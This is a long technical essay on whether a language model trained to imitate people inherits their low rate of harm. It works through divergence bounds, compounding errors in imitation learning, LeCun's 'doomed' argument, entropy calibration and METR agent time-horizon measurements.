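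Some imitators reach this limit. Suppose an imitator has a 9.5% chance at every token of beginning some harmful text that the human would never begin, and otherwise writes exactly as the human would. It gives each of the human's possible tokens 90.5% of the probability the human gives it, so the per-token divergence is ln(1/0.905), or about 0.1 nats. After seven tokens, the imitator has begun the harmful text in about half of its runs. No tighter bound can therefore be derived from the per-token divergence alone.

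### Multiplying ratios

Max-divergence compounds differently. If the imitator never gives any token more than e^d times the probability that the human would give it, the ratio for T tokens is at most the product of T such factors:

Q(B) ≤ e^(T·d) · P(B)

The bound on the harm rate grows exponentially with output length, but it starts from the human's own rate. With d = 0.001, the factor is 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and about 22,000 after 10,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, a harm with a human rate of one in a trillion would happen at most about twice in 100 million outputs. If the per-token Rényi divergence or squared Hellinger distance never exceeds some ceiling, whatever text came before, then its total over T tokens is at most T times that ceiling.

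The table gives the number of tokens at which each limit fails. Its columns measure different things, so a row does not describe a single imitator.

| Per-token value | Total variation: sum reaches 1 | KL(P‖Q): Pinsker at each token reaches 1 | KL(P‖Q): Pinsker on the total reaches 1 | KL(P‖Q): even chance of a harm the human never causes | Max-divergence: one-in-a-trillion harm could be certain |
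|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 10 | 5 | 20 | 7 | 276 |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 45 | 2,000 | 693 | 27,600 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 1,400 | 2 million | 693,000 | 27.6 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 billion | 45,000 | 2 billion | 693 million | 27.6 billion |

For the same harm, the limit on its probability based on KL(Q‖P) reaches 1 at the lengths in the last column, where the total is 27.6 nats. At half those lengths, a cap on max-divergence limits the harm to one in a million outputs, while the same total of KL(Q‖P) allows it in up to 52% of outputs.

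A limit can also be too weak to be useful long before it is vacuous. In the running example of 1,000-token episodes, a total variation distance of one in a million per token allows an extra harm in one episode out of 1,000, which is a thousand times the rate at which the human causes even the minor harm.

### Where the square of the length comes from

The best-known result on this subject contains T² where the bounds above contain T. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that treating imitation as ordinary supervised learning leads to a bound that grows with the square of the episode's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the theorem. If every step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the imitator picks a different action from the human with probability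 ε in the situations the human meets, then the imitator's expected total cost is at most the human's plus T²ε.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) explains the T² growth with a short calculation. The imitator makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. The sum of these products over all t is at most T²ε, and never more than T. The paper also extends the theorem to demonstrators who act at random, as writers do, by replacing the error rate with the average total variation distance per step.

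Driving is the standard illustration. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a learner that watches a person steer and then drives on its own. After one steering error, the car is off-center and the camera shows views that were rare in training. The learner does worse on these views, so it drifts further. In a video-game version, a driver trained this way left the road three or four times per lap, even though its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error. More data did not solve the problem.

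The two rates of growth are easier to see in a simplified case where a car that leaves the road can never return. The human never leaves the road, the imitator leaves it with probability 0.001 at each decision, and every decision from then on adds a loss of 1.

| Decisions in the episode | Chance of leaving the road | Expected decisions spent off the road |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 18.8 |
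| 400 | 33.0% | 70.5 |

Doubling an episode's length roughly doubles the chance of leaving the road and roughly quadruples the time spent off it, because a longer episode offers more chances to leave and more time off the road afterward. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) shows quadratic growth in an example with just three states, two of which are absorbing, so an agent that enters one stays there forever. That result covers tasks with no fixed end, where the effective length depends on how heavily one discounts later costs.

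Ross and colleagues also cite a 2006 example by Kääriäinen from sequence prediction, which is closer to text. A predictor errs with probability ε when it sees the correct previous output, but in use it sees its own previous output. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes fits a sequence of yes-or-no outputs in which one error makes every later output wrong until a second error cancels it. With ε = 0.001 and 100 outputs, the formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not spread.

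These examples prove that the theorem can't be improved without further assumptions, but not that every learner does so badly. Ross and Bagnell's example assumes an imitator with error rate ε, and Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning would imitate the human perfectly in that example after seeing a single recorded episode. They also prove a stronger result for tasks with a finite number S of situations. For any way of learning from N recorded episodes, there is some task where the extra cost is at least on the order of S·T²/N, because no method has any information about what the human would do in a situation missing from the recordings. The result is hard to apply to language, where almost every long text is a new situation and S is far larger than any N.

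Whether an inherited harm bound grows with T or T² depends on the harm being counted. A single irreversible harm, such as deleting a hospital's records, either happens in an episode or does not. It counts as 1 however many steps remain, so the coupling bound applies and the extra probability is at most T·ε. A second theorem from Ross and colleagues covers both cases. Let u be the most that one departure can add to the total harm if the human takes over immediately afterward, and measure ε in the situations that the imitator meets. The extra harm is then at most u·T·ε. If a departure can spoil every later step, u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes T²·ε. If the harm can happen only once in an episode, u is at most 1, and the bound stays at T·ε.

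With an error rate of one in a million and 1,000 tokens, T·ε is 0.001 and T²ε is 1. Someone who read T²ε as a probability of harm would call the bound vacuous at 1,000 tokens, although the correct bound, T·ε, doesn't reach 1 until a million tokens. T²ε is the right count for harms that accumulate, such as when an agent exposes one more patient's file at every step after its first error. Even then, Bagnell notes, T should be read as the effective horizon of the problem, which depends on how long a single mistake can propagate, so it is short for an imitator that recovers quickly.

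### Harmless departures and what follows them

The linear bound treats every departure as if it might lead to harm, though most don't. The coupling argument counts it as a departure when a model writes "big" where the person would have written "large", and also when it begins to write out a password. If only one departure in 10,000 led to harm, the true extra risk would be about T·e/10,000. But neither e nor k includes that fraction, so using it would require separate evidence about what the departures are.

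Harmless differences in word choice can use up the whole allowance. Suppose an imitator differs from a person only in choosing "but" over "however" 51% of the time instead of 50%. After 10,000 such choices, the total variation distance between their texts is about 0.68, and the KL divergence is about 2 nats. The general limit on the probability of a rare harm is then 86%, even though this imitator is exactly as safe as the person.

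The bounds also make no assumption about behavior after the first departure. Cohen and colleagues, who study environments that never restart, warn that one mistake "can lead to completely different events". In their example, an imitator emails potential clients in place of a sales representative. One wrong promise changes the client's next message, and the imitator may have no recording of how the human would answer it. KL(P‖Q) gives no information about that answer if the human would never have made the promise.

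For a single harm, the bound still holds but is pessimistic, because the calculation counts every run that departs as harmful. In practice, many departures do no harm. A person who misstates a figure often corrects it a sentence later, and an imitator may have learned to do the same.

A more serious weakness is that e and k are averages over the situations in which people supplied the data. Suppose one human episode in 100,000 begins with a question about a dangerous drug dose, and the imitator always answers it harmfully while the human never does. Over 1,000-token episodes, this adds only about 10⁻⁸ to the average distance per token. The bound holds as long as such questions remain that rare. If users ask them in one episode out of ten, the imitator answers harmfully in 10% of episodes, even though its weights and its measured error on the original data haven't changed.

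## When the bound need not grow with length

The bounds in the previous section assume a fixed gap per token and add it up over T tokens. But longer demonstrations also contain more tokens to learn from, so an imitator trained on them may have a smaller gap at each token. Under certain conditions the two effects cancel, and the distance between the human's trajectories and the imitator's does not depend on length.

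### Treating each episode as one observation

Foster and colleagues prove this for behavior cloning with log loss, the loss that language models are trained on. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies and picks the one with the lowest total log loss on n recorded episodes. Suppose also that the set is realizable, which means that it contains the demonstrator's true policy. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

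H² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

Here H² is the squared Hellinger distance between whole trajectories, and |Π| is the number of policies in the set. T doesn't appear.

The proof treats each episode as a single observation. The log losses of an episode's tokens add up to the negative log probability of the whole trajectory, apart from the environment's contribution, which is the same for every policy. The policy with the lowest loss therefore makes the n recorded trajectories most probable. A wrong policy can have the lowest loss only if the recordings are at least as probable under it as under the true policy. For one recording, the square root of the ratio of the wrong policy's probability to the true policy's is 1 − H²/2 on average, so the chance of this happening over n recordings is at most (1 − H²/2)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nH²/2). Multiplying by |Π| to allow for every wrong policy and setting the result equal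 to δ gives the bound.

A bound that does not grow with length is consistent with the chain rule, by which per-token gaps add up. If the total stays fixed as T grows, the average gap per token must shrink like 1/T, which is possible because n episodes contain n·T tokens. If the total amount of text is instead fixed at N tokens, the number of demonstrations is N/T and the bound becomes 2T·ln(|Π|/δ)/N, which grows with length again. The length-free bound therefore requires as many demonstrations of a long task as of a short one. It also requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, because with separate parameters for each step, ln|Π| grows in proportion to T.

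### From distance to harm

Foster and colleagues first consider a deterministic demonstrator, who always acts the same way in the same situation. Let ρ be the probability that the imitator would disagree with the human somewhere in an episode. ρ is the same along the human's trajectories as along the imitator's, because an episode without disagreement is the same for both. This symmetry avoids the factor of T that older proofs added when moving from the human's situations to the imitator's. Since ρ is at most 4H², the extra harm is at most 4R·H², where R is the most harm that one episode can contain. If a harm can happen only once, R is 1 and the bound does not contain T; if it can recur at every step, R is T and the bound grows linearly with T, whereas the classic bound grows with T².

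People who write are not deterministic. For a demonstrator who acts at random, the theorem has an additional term, √(6σ²·H²), where σ² is at most the variance of the total harm in the human's own episodes. If the harm either happens once or doesn't happen, that variance is P(B)(1 − P(B)), which is at most P(B). Multiplying out the Hellinger limit (√P(B) + H)² gives a result of the same shape:

Q(B) ≤ P(B) + 2H·√P(B) + H²

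The middle term falls only like 1/√n as demonstrations accumulate, while the last falls like 1/n. But if the human causes a harm less often than H², the whole limit is below 4H², which halves when the number of demonstrations doubles. Halving the middle term alone would take four times as many demonstrations. Rare harms therefore get nearly the same fast rate as a deterministic demonstrator would give. Recurring harms don't, because their variance can be of order T². Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any method of imitating a random demonstrator on such a task needs on the order of T² demonstrations.

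### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction on tasks whose length they could vary. In each task they recorded episodes from a trained network, the demonstrator, and trained a fresh network to imitate it. They gave both networks the same architecture so that the imitator could in principle match the demonstrator exactly. They scaled the rewards so that the range of possible totals did not grow with length.

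In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walking task, the imitator's shortfall stayed about the same as episodes grew from 50 to 500 steps. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, the shortfall shrank slightly, perhaps because longer episodes contain more recorded actions. The shortfall grew slightly in a simple driving game. During one Walker2d training run, the estimated Hellinger distance closely tracked the imitator's reward, which supports using that distance as the measure of success.

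In the text generation experiment, by contrast, the imitator failed more often as the required answer got longer, with the number of demonstrations fixed. A small transformer had to close every open bracket in a string in the right order, and received a reward of 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 otherwise. Foster and colleagues attribute the result to longer answers needing a more complex policy, which makes the relevant set of policies grow with T. The size of the demonstrator's weights, a rough stand-in for complexity, did increase with length.

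That explanation is consistent with the theorem, but it limits how far the theorem applies to language. The bound is independent of length only if longer tasks don't need more complex policies than short ones. Walking 500 steps takes much the same policy as walking 50, but a 10,000-token contract has to stay consistent with itself in ways that a 200-token email does not.

### How many demonstrations a language model would need

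The bound has ln|Π| where the earlier ones had T, and for a large network ln|Π| is enormous. A model with 10¹¹ parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10¹² bits to set, so ln|Π| is about 1.1 × 10¹². The choice of δ hardly matters, since asking for a failure probability of one in a billion adds only 21. For a harm that the human never causes, the limit on Q(B) is H² itself. Holding it below one in a million takes

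n = 2 × (1.1 × 10¹²) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ demonstrations

If each of the eight billion people on Earth recorded 10,000 episodes a year, they would need nearly 28,000 years. A limit of one in a trillion would take a million times longer.

With fewer than about 2 × 10¹² demonstrations, the bound is above 1 at every length, so it places no limit on the probability. For example, a training set of 10¹³ tokens divided into texts of 1,000 tokens contains 10¹⁰ demonstrations, which gives a bound of about 220.

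Training must also find the policy with the lowest loss, or come close. Foster and colleagues show that stopping short adds a term to the bound proportional to the excess loss, with no further factor of T. But the excess is measured per episode, so it still grows with length if the excess per token is fixed. A training run that ends 0.001 nats per token above the minimum is 1 nat above it on a 1,000-token episode.

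### Tighter generalization bounds

A generalization bound limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) attributes the failure of the classical bounds for language models largely to the models' very large number of parameters. The formula above has the same weakness, because it counts every setting the parameters could take, however implausible. A common remedy is to compress the trained model and use the length of the compressed description instead. But 10¹⁰ demonstrations would guarantee a rate below one in a million only if the description were at most about 900 bytes long, the size of 450 of the model's 10¹¹ parameters.

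Compression has nevertheless produced bounds that are not vacuous by the field's usual standard. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, 2024) count individual tokens as data points instead of whole documents. This gives them far more data, so they can compress the model less severely. Their bounds cover models up to LLaMA2-70B, whereas earlier bounds were vacuous for models with billions of parameters.

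The bound can be tighter still for larger models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose parameters and training tokens grow in proportion. Its bound tightens with scale because the loss varies less and because rounding the weights to a fixed number of bits degrades the model less. The simple formula wouldn't improve, since it would give the same limit for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the demonstrations.

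But these bounds are on average prediction loss, and "non-vacuous" is a much weaker standard for that loss than for a harm. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), a bound is non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from guessing tokens at random. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, random guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits per token, the bound is 14.84 bits, and the measured loss is 7.37 bits. Even if all 7.37 bits reflect the unpredictability of human text, the bound allows a per-token gap of 7.5 bits, or 5.2 nats. By the limit 1 − e^(−T·k), a model with that gap could have a 99.4% chance of starting a harmful text with its first token.

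To keep a harm that the human never causes below one in a million over 1,000 tokens, the gap would have to be about 10⁻⁹ nats, five billion times smaller. Better compression will narrow the difference, but the bounds would have to improve enormously. A bound on average loss also doesn't give the gap unless we know how unpredictable human text is.

### When no available policy matches the human

The length-free bound also depends on realizability, which means that the set of policies the model can represent includes the true one. For a language model, this set is almost certainly misspecified, because no finite network is likely to represent the exact distribution of everything that people write.

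Researchers can test this directly in robots. Many robot policies see only the last one or two camera frames, while the people who demonstrate a task remember what they did earlier, so these policies can't reproduce their behavior exactly. Such policies tend to work better if they carry out several planned actions before looking again, which many researchers have explained as protection against compounding errors. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compared demonstrators whose actions depended on the past with demonstrators who reacted only to the current situation. In a furniture-assembly task, whether demonstrators relied on the past affected the best number of actions between looks much more than measures against compounding errors did. Once the policies had a long enough memory, they did best by replanning at every step.

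In theory, the bound can depend on length again under misspecification, when the set of policies doesn't include the human's. Let b be the squared Hellinger distance from the human to the best policy in the set. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, even with unlimited data and perfect optimization, next-token training with log loss can produce a policy whose distance from the human is of order T·b, or constant once T·b is large. They also prove an upper bound of roughly T·b·ln W, where W is the largest factor by which the human's probability for an action can exceed a policy's. If W is unbounded, the error can be large however small b is.

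Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example of where the factor of T comes from. A model writes T digits, each 0 or 1, and has one adjustable parameter θ between 0 and 1. After most prompts, the human flips a fair coin for every digit. After a rare prompt, one in T, the human writes only ones. At θ = 0 the model always flips fair coins, so it is wrong only after the rare prompt, and its squared Hellinger distance from the human is about 2/T. At θ = 1 it writes ones 73% of the time after the rare prompt, but its coin becomes unfair by about 1/(4√T) after ordinary prompts.

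Log loss is lower at θ = 1 than at θ = 0. The rare prompt occurs in only one episode out of T, but it then contributes T badly predicted digits, so at θ = 0 it adds an average of 0.69 nats per episode, however long the episodes are. Moving to θ = 1 cuts that average by 0.38 nats and adds only about 0.13 nats on the ordinary prompts. But the model still predicts the rare prompt badly, and it now has a small bias on nearly every other prompt. Repeated over T digits, that bias raises the squared Hellinger distance to about 0.06, which for texts of 10,000 digits is about 300 times the distance at θ = 0.

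### What it costs to avoid the factor of T

Changing the loss function may not help. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that fits the policy one position at a time incurs a factor of order T on some task, even if it knows the human's distribution exactly. When each position has its own parameters, this includes every objective that sums a separate loss for each token. The theorem is limited because language models share parameters across positions and because b is only 2^(−T) in the task used for the proof. At T = 100 that is about 10⁻³⁰, so multiplying it by 100 would make no practical difference. Jiang and colleagues' example has neither limitation, but it concerns only log loss.

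Comparing policies on whole trajectories can avoid the factor of T. The ρ-estimator, developed by the statisticians Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé, gives each recorded trajectory a score between −1 and 1, based on how much more probable one policy makes it than a rival does. It then picks the policy that does best against its strongest rival. A badly predicted trajectory can shift the comparison by only a limited amount, whereas its log loss can grow in proportion to T. Rohatgi and colleagues show that, at any length, this method reaches a distance of order b plus a term of order ln(|Π|/δ)/n. The recordings therefore contain enough information to avoid growth with T, but searching over every policy and every rival is impractical for a large network.

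Work by Rohatgi and colleagues suggests that no efficient algorithm can do as well. They study a simplified language model in which training adjusts only the weights on a fixed list of features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they prove that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, or even to certain functions that grow more slowly than any power of T. They left open whether one could achieve an intermediate factor, such as √T.

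Jiang and colleagues answered that question in November 2026. For models of this kind with only two possible tokens, they give an efficient algorithm whose factor is of order √T, or the number of parameters if that is smaller. The algorithm reduces the weight of the few trajectories that influence the parameters most. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can do better than √T for every number of parameters if it must return a model from the original set. The proof assumes only, as is widely believed, that fast randomized algorithms can't solve every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

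The table gives the resulting squared Hellinger distance if the best available policy is at b = 10⁻⁶, all constant factors are 1, and data is unlimited.

| Tokens per episode | Next-token log loss (T·b) | Jiang and colleagues' algorithm (√T·b) | ρ-estimator (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 million | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |

Going from T to √T would be a large improvement for long outputs, but nobody has shown that it holds for neural networks. Even the bound in the last column includes b, which more data can't reduce, so this argument can't give an arbitrarily small limit on harm for a misspecified imitator.

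Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, dispute that length amplifies misspecification at all. They prove that if one measures the gap by KL(P‖Q) over whole texts, ordinary training comes within a constant factor of the best available policy at any length. They call the factor of T an artifact of Hellinger distance. For a limit on harm, though, changing the measure only moves the dependence on length to other terms. The error from limited data now grows in proportion to T, which they prove is unavoidable, and the best policy's own KL divergence is a sum of T per-token gaps. In the coin example, no value of θ brings the divergence below 0.31 nats. A divergence of that size allows a harm that the human never causes in up to 27% of episodes, while the Hellinger limit at θ = 0 is only 2/T.

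### Learning to recover from errors

Another approach is to teach the imitator what to do after an error. In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, the imitator acts on its own during training. The human then labels each situation it reached with the action they would have taken. The imitator adds these labeled situations to its data, retrains and repeats the process, so the data come to include the situations that its own errors lead to.

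According to Foster and colleagues, DAgger is guaranteed to add extra harm of at most order μ·T·ln|Π|/n when the demonstrator is deterministic. The recoverability parameter μ, like u in the earlier theorem from Ross and colleagues, is the most harm that one wrong action can add if the human then takes over. The bound therefore grows linearly with T only when errors can be repaired quickly.

Behavior cloning with log loss achieves linear growth for a deterministic demonstrator if all steps share parameters. Foster and colleagues prove that asking the human for labels can't improve on this for every set of policies, though it can help a great deal in particular cases. In one of their examples, the human's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but correcting a wrong first action is simple. Cloning has to learn the pattern, which takes many demonstrations, while DAgger can learn only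 the correction, which takes a few episodes.

Recoverability concerns the errors a human could repair, but an imitator that has only watched good performances may not have learned to repair them. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured whether imitators recover from small errors in simulated robot tasks such as lifting a can or opening a drawer. Goyal added an error to one action, about as large as the policy's typical prediction error, and let the policy replan at every later step. Goyal then compared this run with one that used the same random draws but had no added error. A state counted as stable if the difference between the two runs clearly shrank, at a rate that would at least halve it over 24 steps.

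In each of the ten tasks with a trained policy to test, only 3 to 88 states were stable, while hundreds were not. In most of the other states, the difference grew or showed no clear change. Replanning often stopped an error from clearly growing but rarely made it shrink. The evidence comes from one independent researcher's simulations, and the results for many states were unclear because the difference changed by less than a factor of two. The errors tended to level off. When the robot replayed recorded actions for a lifting task without replanning, 70% of states showed clear growth over 8 steps, but only 21% did over 24. Goyal concludes that developers who want policies to recover should train them on deliberately disturbed situations, because ordinary imitation doesn't reliably teach recovery.

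When a harm is irreversible, such as an agent deleting a hospital's only copy of its records, a human who takes over afterwards cannot undo it, so μ is the full size of the harm. If that size is counted as 1, DAgger's guarantee is of order T·ln|Π|/n, which is worse by a factor of T than the guarantee for cloning with log loss. Practice in recovering can still help before the harm occurs, since an agent that has opened the wrong folder can close it. But DAgger gathers its data by letting an imperfect imitator act, so developers would have to simulate the deletion or block it during training, because otherwise the records could be gone before the human corrects the agent.

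## Whether errors in language models build up with length

The bounds so far limit how much error could build up over a long output, but how much actually builds up in a language model is an empirical question. One well-known argument holds that errors must accumulate so fast that long outputs fail. Researchers have since tested many of its assumptions empirically.

### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument in March 2023 at a New York University debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token, adds it to its own input, and then writes the next. LeCun's argument has three premises:

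1. Every token has the same probability e of taking the output outside the set of correct answers.
2. These errors are independent of one another.
3. Once the output is wrong, no later token can put it right.

An output of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual example before arguing against it: with an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. LeCun accepted that training can reduce e. In posts collected on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he added that reinforcement learning from human feedback may do so too, but that the exponential divergence remains. Halving a small e only doubles the length at which an output has a given chance of being correct.

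The coupling argument gave the same expression as the lowest possible chance that the human and the imitator write identical texts. LeCun needs all three premises because he uses this worst case as a forecast. The limit itself holds without them, since it allows any dependence between errors and counts only the first departure. Objections to LeCun can therefore show that models do better than the limit, but they don't tighten it.

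Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, also accepts the algebra, but considers it an open question whether errors are independent and unrecoverable in trained systems that have a verifier to check their work.

### Replies to the three premises

Arbuzov and colleagues attack the first premise, that every token is equally risky. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. They call these key tokens and give factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic as examples. If k of the n tokens are key, their formula is

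P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all others. They argue that e_non approaches zero as context accumulates. Suppose it is zero, e_key is 0.001, and the output has 10,000 tokens. If every token were key, the output would be correct 0.005% of the time. With 900 key tokens the figure is 41%, and with 100 it is 90%.

The result depends on how k, the number of key tokens, grows with length, and there is little evidence on that. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, k grows in proportion to n, and correctness still decays exponentially, but 11 times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that k grows more slowly than n, or stops growing, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of critical decisions. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.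 Key tokens may also be the wrong ones to count for a rare harm, since a model could begin a harmful text at a token that depends very little on distant context.

Errors are not independent either. Arbuzov and colleagues describe how a wrong key token commits a model to a false claim, after which it writes fluent text consistent with that claim. For a given average error rate, this clustering makes error-free outputs more common, but an output with one error is likely to contain many. If errors come in groups of ten, only about a tenth as many outputs contain any.

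Gwern Branwen challenged the third premise in a discussion under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*. A model that reasons in text can write a wrong answer and later correct it, so its probability of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Models now do this routinely, but it helps with irreversible harms only if the model corrects the mistake before acting.

### How far models are from human text

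A better forecast would start from the per-token gap. Researchers can't observe that gap directly, because log loss also includes the unpredictability of human text. Instead, they train many models of different sizes, fit a formula to their losses, and use it to estimate the loss that an infinitely large model with infinite data would still have.

The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a model called Chinchilla. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, they estimated the loss per token, in nats, as

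L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Scaling cannot reduce the constant, so the reducible loss is the sum of the other two terms. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, that sum is about 0.25 nats per token. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). Their fit has a constant of 1.82 and gives Chinchilla a reducible loss of about 0.16 nats per token.

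With a gap of this size, the general limit on a harm that the human never causes, 1 − e^(−T·k), passes 50% at the third token under the first fit and at the fifth under the second. If the corrected formula still holds at larger scales, a model with a trillion parameters and 100 trillion training tokens would have a gap of about 0.05 nats, and the limit would pass 50% at the fifteenth token. The limit is therefore practically vacuous for any output of useful length.

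The estimates are also much less certain than their decimals suggest. The two constants, fitted to largely the same experiments, differ by 0.13 nats, which is nearly as much as the whole corrected gap. Both fits may also understate the gap, because a model's log loss is only an upper bound on the true entropy of text, as Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) point out in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*. If human writing contains patterns that no model of this type can learn, the fitted constant includes them, and the real gap is larger than the reducible loss. Measuring the entropy directly would require the same person to continue the same text many times with no memory of earlier attempts. An uncertainty of a tenth of a nat matters little when comparing two models, but it rules out confirming a gap of a billionth of a nat, the size needed in the earlier example to keep the probability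 of a harm below one in a million over 1,000 tokens.

### Entropy that rises during generation

Comparing a model's own writing with human writing avoids part of this problem. If a model imitated human writing perfectly, its entropy, the average unpredictability of its own text, would equal its log loss on human text. Cao and colleagues call a model entropy calibrated when the two are equal. Braverman and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019). According to Cao and colleagues, Braverman's team found that the two quantities match early in a generated text, but that the entropy per token then rises as the text gets longer. Braverman's team also proved that even an accurate model's entropy can drift from its log loss by an amount that grows with the square root of the position in the text.

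Cao and colleagues repeated the measurement on four model families with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model received 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens. On human text, the log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly with position. In the models' own text, the entropy per token started close to that loss and kept rising. This is consistent with the theory of compounding errors, in which a model can predict human text equally well at every position while its own text becomes steadily less human.

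Larger models did little better on prose. The calibration error, the difference between entropy and log loss, scaled with model size to the power of about −0.05, so a model ten times larger had an error only 11% smaller. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size halved the error. The newer families improved somewhat faster with size, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose and −0.35 for code.

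Cao and colleagues explain the difference with a toy model that derails whenever it writes a word that appeared only once in its training data. If the frequency of the i-th most common word is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of writing one of these rare words after m training tokens is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). In prose α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and the chance barely falls with more training, because more text keeps bringing in new rare words. In the programming data α was 1.5, which gives an exponent of −0.33. The match is suggestive but rests on only three datasets, and Cao and colleagues say that it needs more testing.

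Deployed assistants nevertheless write long, coherent texts. Cao and colleagues attribute this to sampling at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and to instruction tuning, which trains the model to follow requests. Both lowered the entropy but raised the log loss on human text. A higher log loss means a larger KL(P‖Q), so these adjustments weaken the inherited harm bound, even where they make the model safer in practice. Cao and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm could correct the entropy without raising the log loss if it could predict the entropy of each continuation, but they consider their own version impractical.

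### Half-lives and time horizons

Most recent evidence on error accumulation comes from agents working on long tasks. Failure rates on these tasks don't measure how far an agent departs from human behavior, because people fail too and an agent can succeed in a way that no person would. Developers have also trained current agents well beyond imitation, largely by rewarding success. This evidence therefore can't settle whether a model inherits a person's low rate of harm.

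METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives agents software tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can run unattended.

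Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025. A year later, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published its latest update in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR's update estimates GPT-6 Astra's horizon at roughly a human work week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

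The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the suite it introduced in January. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes.

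Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was about 0.25. Ord took the rough fit as a sign that agents at the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict 0.4%.

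If the failure rate is constant within a task, an increase in the horizon from 59 minutes to a 40-hour week means that the rate fell from 1.2% to 0.03% per minute. So LeCun's e, or a similar quantity, has fallen about fortyfold in less than two years.

Ord withdrew the constant rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's finding that a Weibull curve fits better:

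P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

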